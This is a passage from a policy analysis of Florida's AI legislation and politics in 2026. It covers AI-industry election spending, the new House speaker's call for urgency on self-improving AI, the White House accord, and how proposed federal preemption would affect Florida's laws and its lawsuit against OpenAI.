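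Both groups got the winner they wanted, but it is hard to tell from the result how much their money mattered. Donalds was far ahead in the Republican primary before most of it arrived, and he raised over $150 million more than Jolly, according to *Florida stays red* (Payne, 2026). The two groups had spent about $4 million by August, less than 3% of that difference. The true total may be larger. Aubrey Jewett, a political scientist at the University of Central Florida, told WGCU (2026) that political committees often pass money among themselves, which makes it hard to trace who is supporting whom.

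The groups may have been buying access more than votes. Bela Sullivan of Issue One, a government ethics group, said the groups disagreed about AI policy but agreed that "money gets you in the room". Donalds's campaign replied that he answered only to the people of Florida. His first decision on an AI bill will be better evidence of the groups' influence than the election was.

The two networks opposed each other in Florida's 25th congressional district, on the Atlantic coast. Public First supported Scott Singer, a former mayor of Boca Raton, in the Republican primary, while Leading the Future supported the Democratic congressman Jared Moskowitz.

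### The new speaker's call for urgency

The Florida House had twice refused to take up the AI Bill of Rights under Speaker Danny Perez, who wanted the federal government to act first. His successor, Sam Garrison, took over on 17 November and urged members in his first speech to treat AI as urgent. Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan (2026), in *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term*, contrasted his speech with the chamber's two years of deferring to the federal government.

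Garrison warned about AI systems that improve themselves too quickly for people to understand or control, and said many people in the technology industry expected such systems within a year or two. He told the chamber, "This is not science fiction," according to The Miami Focal's *Florida Legislature Opens New Term With Affordability and AI Warnings* (2026). He announced an Advanced Technology & Digital Security Committee to study AI and other new technologies and oversee the state's technology services.

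This was a sharp change for Garrison, who had stood beside Perez in April and supported the refusal. But it was consistent with Perez's indication that month, reported by the Miami Herald, that Garrison would deal with AI if Congress did not, and by November Congress still had not. Garrison had also been paying attention to the subject since at least January, when Jax Today's *Rep. Garrison predicts AI debate as legislative session begins* (2026) quoted him as expecting AI to be "probably the biggest area of tension" of the year after property tax.

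Perez had been feuding with DeSantis, and passing the AI Bill of Rights would have given DeSantis a victory. The change of governor may make it easier for Garrison to pass a similar bill in 2027, since doing so would no longer hand DeSantis a win.

Garrison's speech warned of a different danger from the one the AI Bill of Rights addressed. The bill did not require developers to test models, report accidents or limit how far a system could improve itself. A legislature that took his warning literally would pass something closer to New York's law on frontier models. Garrison created a committee but did not, in the reported parts of his speech, commit to either kind of law.

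A dedicated committee could still help AI bills advance. The House version of the AI Bill of Rights died in a subcommittee on information technology budgets and policy (Florida Senate, 2026). If the new committee handles AI bills, its chair will have a reason to hear them, though the speaker will decide which bills reach the floor.

### The Senate and the 2027 session

Jim Boyd, a Republican from Bradenton, became president of the Senate on the same day. He made affordability his priority but gave few details. *Affordability, artificial intelligence and more* (Soule, 2026) listed AI among the two leaders' priorities for the next two years, but the reported remarks about AI's dangers were Garrison's. Boyd did not vote against the AI Bill of Rights in March or April. The Senate passed the bill by large majorities both times, so the Senate is unlikely to be the main obstacle in 2027.

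If legislators start again from that text, they will find that the new leaders support some clauses and have said little about others. Donalds wants stronger protection for likenesses and has defended state rules to protect children, which would include the bill's requirements for parental consent and conversation records for companion chatbots. He has said less about the hourly notices for adults, the ban on selling users' data, or the limits on AI in primary schools. Uthmeier wants criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots contribute to crimes. The bill contained only civil penalties and private damages, so his proposal would need new clauses or a separate bill.

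The election also left Democrats with 50 of the 120 seats in the House, their largest caucus in decades. Republicans can still pass an ordinary AI bill alone, but a new version of April's confidentiality bill for AI investigations would need two-thirds of the votes. If every member voted, that would be 80, so Republicans would need about ten Democrats to support it.

One argument against passing new AI laws is that legislators should first review the protections Florida already has. Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Tallahassee, made this argument in *Florida's AI Laws Are Stronger Than You Think* (Loesel, 2026). He wrote before the 2026 session that legislators had already filed at least 32 bills on AI. His advice is sensible for deepfakes, where two overlapping acts from 2025 had already confused readers of the statute book. It is less persuasive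 for companion chatbots, since no Florida statute regulates how they must treat a child.

AI bills will also have to compete for the legislature's time. Voters approved Amendment 3, a property tax cut that Garrison expects to cost local governments about $12 billion, and the legislature faces a special session on it. The House is considering rules that would set earlier deadlines for filing bills and let members rewrite and pass a bill on the same day. The changes would help the leadership move quickly on AI if it wanted to, but would leave critics little time to find drafting problems.

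### The White House accord

Florida's leaders were becoming more willing to legislate while the federal government was relying on promises from companies. On 29 September, the day after Florida asked a court to halt OpenAI's new models, Trump met AI executives at the White House. They signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

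Deadlines for the accord were set in December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The voluntary accord is not federal law, so it does not displace Florida law, but it could affect Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI. Florida wants OpenAI to stop developing models until it has independent safeguards, and OpenAI could argue that an outside auditor is such a safeguard. Uthmeier could respond that OpenAI hires the auditor and that no court can enforce the accord. Much would depend on whether the auditor can stop a dangerous project or only report on it.

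The accord might give Uthmeier another argument. If a company tells the public that it meets the accord's standards but does not, a Florida court could treat the statement as deceptive under FDUTPA, the state's consumer-protection law. The company could then face legal consequences in Florida over a promise the White House cannot enforce, though only for what it told consumers.

### Congress before and after the midterms

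Congress had shown little interest in acting before the elections. In September, the speaker of the US House, Mike Johnson, said that Congress would not take the lead on AI and should resist imposing "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, 2026). On the day of the accord, he again offered no legislation, only "steady hands", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He predicted that people would remember the meeting itself as one of the most historic ever held (Speaker of the House Mike Johnson, *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*, 2026).

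Johnson's position weakened Perez's argument that Florida should wait. Perez had expected Congress to address AI soon, but Johnson, the leader of his party in the US House, was now saying that Congress would not lead.

Democrats then won both chambers of Congress and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) said strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. If he vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override him.

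This makes a federal law that only blocks state rules less likely, since Democrats would have little reason to agree to one without getting something in return. It is easier to imagine a bargain in which Democrats get binding federal duties for AI developers and Trump gets the single national rulebook he wants. Florida could then lose some of its powers under a law that regulates AI companies more strictly than Florida does.

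### Which Florida measures a federal law could displace

The bipartisan US House draft of June 2026 would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Its effect on Florida would depend on how that phrase is interpreted. The draft will have to start again in the new Congress if the old one ends without passing it, but its wording is a useful guide to what a narrow federal law might do.

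A law on who may open a chatbot account regulates the use of a finished product, so it probably does not target development. On that reading, the draft would not affect Florida's existing statutes or most of the AI Bill of Rights. The data-centre act comes closest to targeting development, because companies train models in data centres, but it applies regardless of what the computers there are used for.

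The ten-year ban that the US House passed in 2025, before the Senate removed it, was much broader. It covered state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted provisions that carry a criminal penalty, as well as general laws that treated AI the same as other systems with comparable functions. The table gives the likely effect of each wording on Florida, though courts could disagree about several entries.

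| Florida measure | Draft of June 2026 | A ban worded like the 2025 one |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre act (enacted) | Probably unaffected | Probably unaffected |
| Crimes of making or sharing sexual deepfakes (enacted) | Unaffected | Exempt as criminal law |
| Opt-out from profiling (enacted) | Unaffected | At risk |
| Parental controls on companion chatbots (failed in 2026) | Probably unaffected | Barred |
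| Criminal penalties for AI companies (proposed) | At risk if the offence concerns how a company trains a model | Exempt as criminal law |
| Safety rules for self-improving models (no bill yet described) | Barred | Barred, unless criminal |
| Consumer-protection lawsuit against OpenAI (pending) | Mostly unaffected | Exempt if Florida treats comparable products the same way |

Federal law is therefore more likely to block action on Garrison's new concern than on DeSantis's old one. Even the narrow draft would block a state law based on Garrison's warning about self-improving models. The chatbot rules that Perez refused to consider would have a better chance of surviving if the House passed them.

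Congress could also write exceptions into a broader law, such as those for child safety and government purchasing in Trump's December 2025 order. A law with those exceptions would still allow the AI Bill of Rights' parental controls and limits on government contracts, but would probably block the hourly notices for adults and the ban on selling their data.

#### Why the lawsuit is harder to displace

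FDUTPA applies to car dealers and exterminators as well as AI companies, so it does not target AI. A federal law aimed at AI statutes could leave FDUTPA in force, and Uthmeier could keep arguing that OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT's safety. Congress would have to go further to stop him, for example by barring states from *applying* any law to an AI model.

The state's negligence and defective-product claims rest largely on rules that judges developed, so whether a federal AI law blocked them would depend heavily on its wording. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued an engine maker after a propeller killed his wife. Federal law barred states from enforcing "a law or regulation" on boat safety that differed from the federal standard, but the Supreme Court held that this did not cover his claims under judge-made law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter had burst during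 a patient's heart procedure. Federal law barred states from imposing different "requirements" on medical devices, and the court held that this blocked the patient's claims. If Congress used the word "requirements" in an AI law, OpenAI would have a much better chance of defeating these claims in Florida's case.

The request to halt development of new models is the most vulnerable part of the lawsuit. Even under the June draft, OpenAI could argue that a court order against developing models has the same effect as a state law against it. Florida could reply that the draft concerns what a *law* targets, and that a general consumer law does not change its target when a judge applies it to an AI company. That reply is reasonable, but it would be more convincing for an order about advertising or children's data than for one that stopped OpenAI's research.
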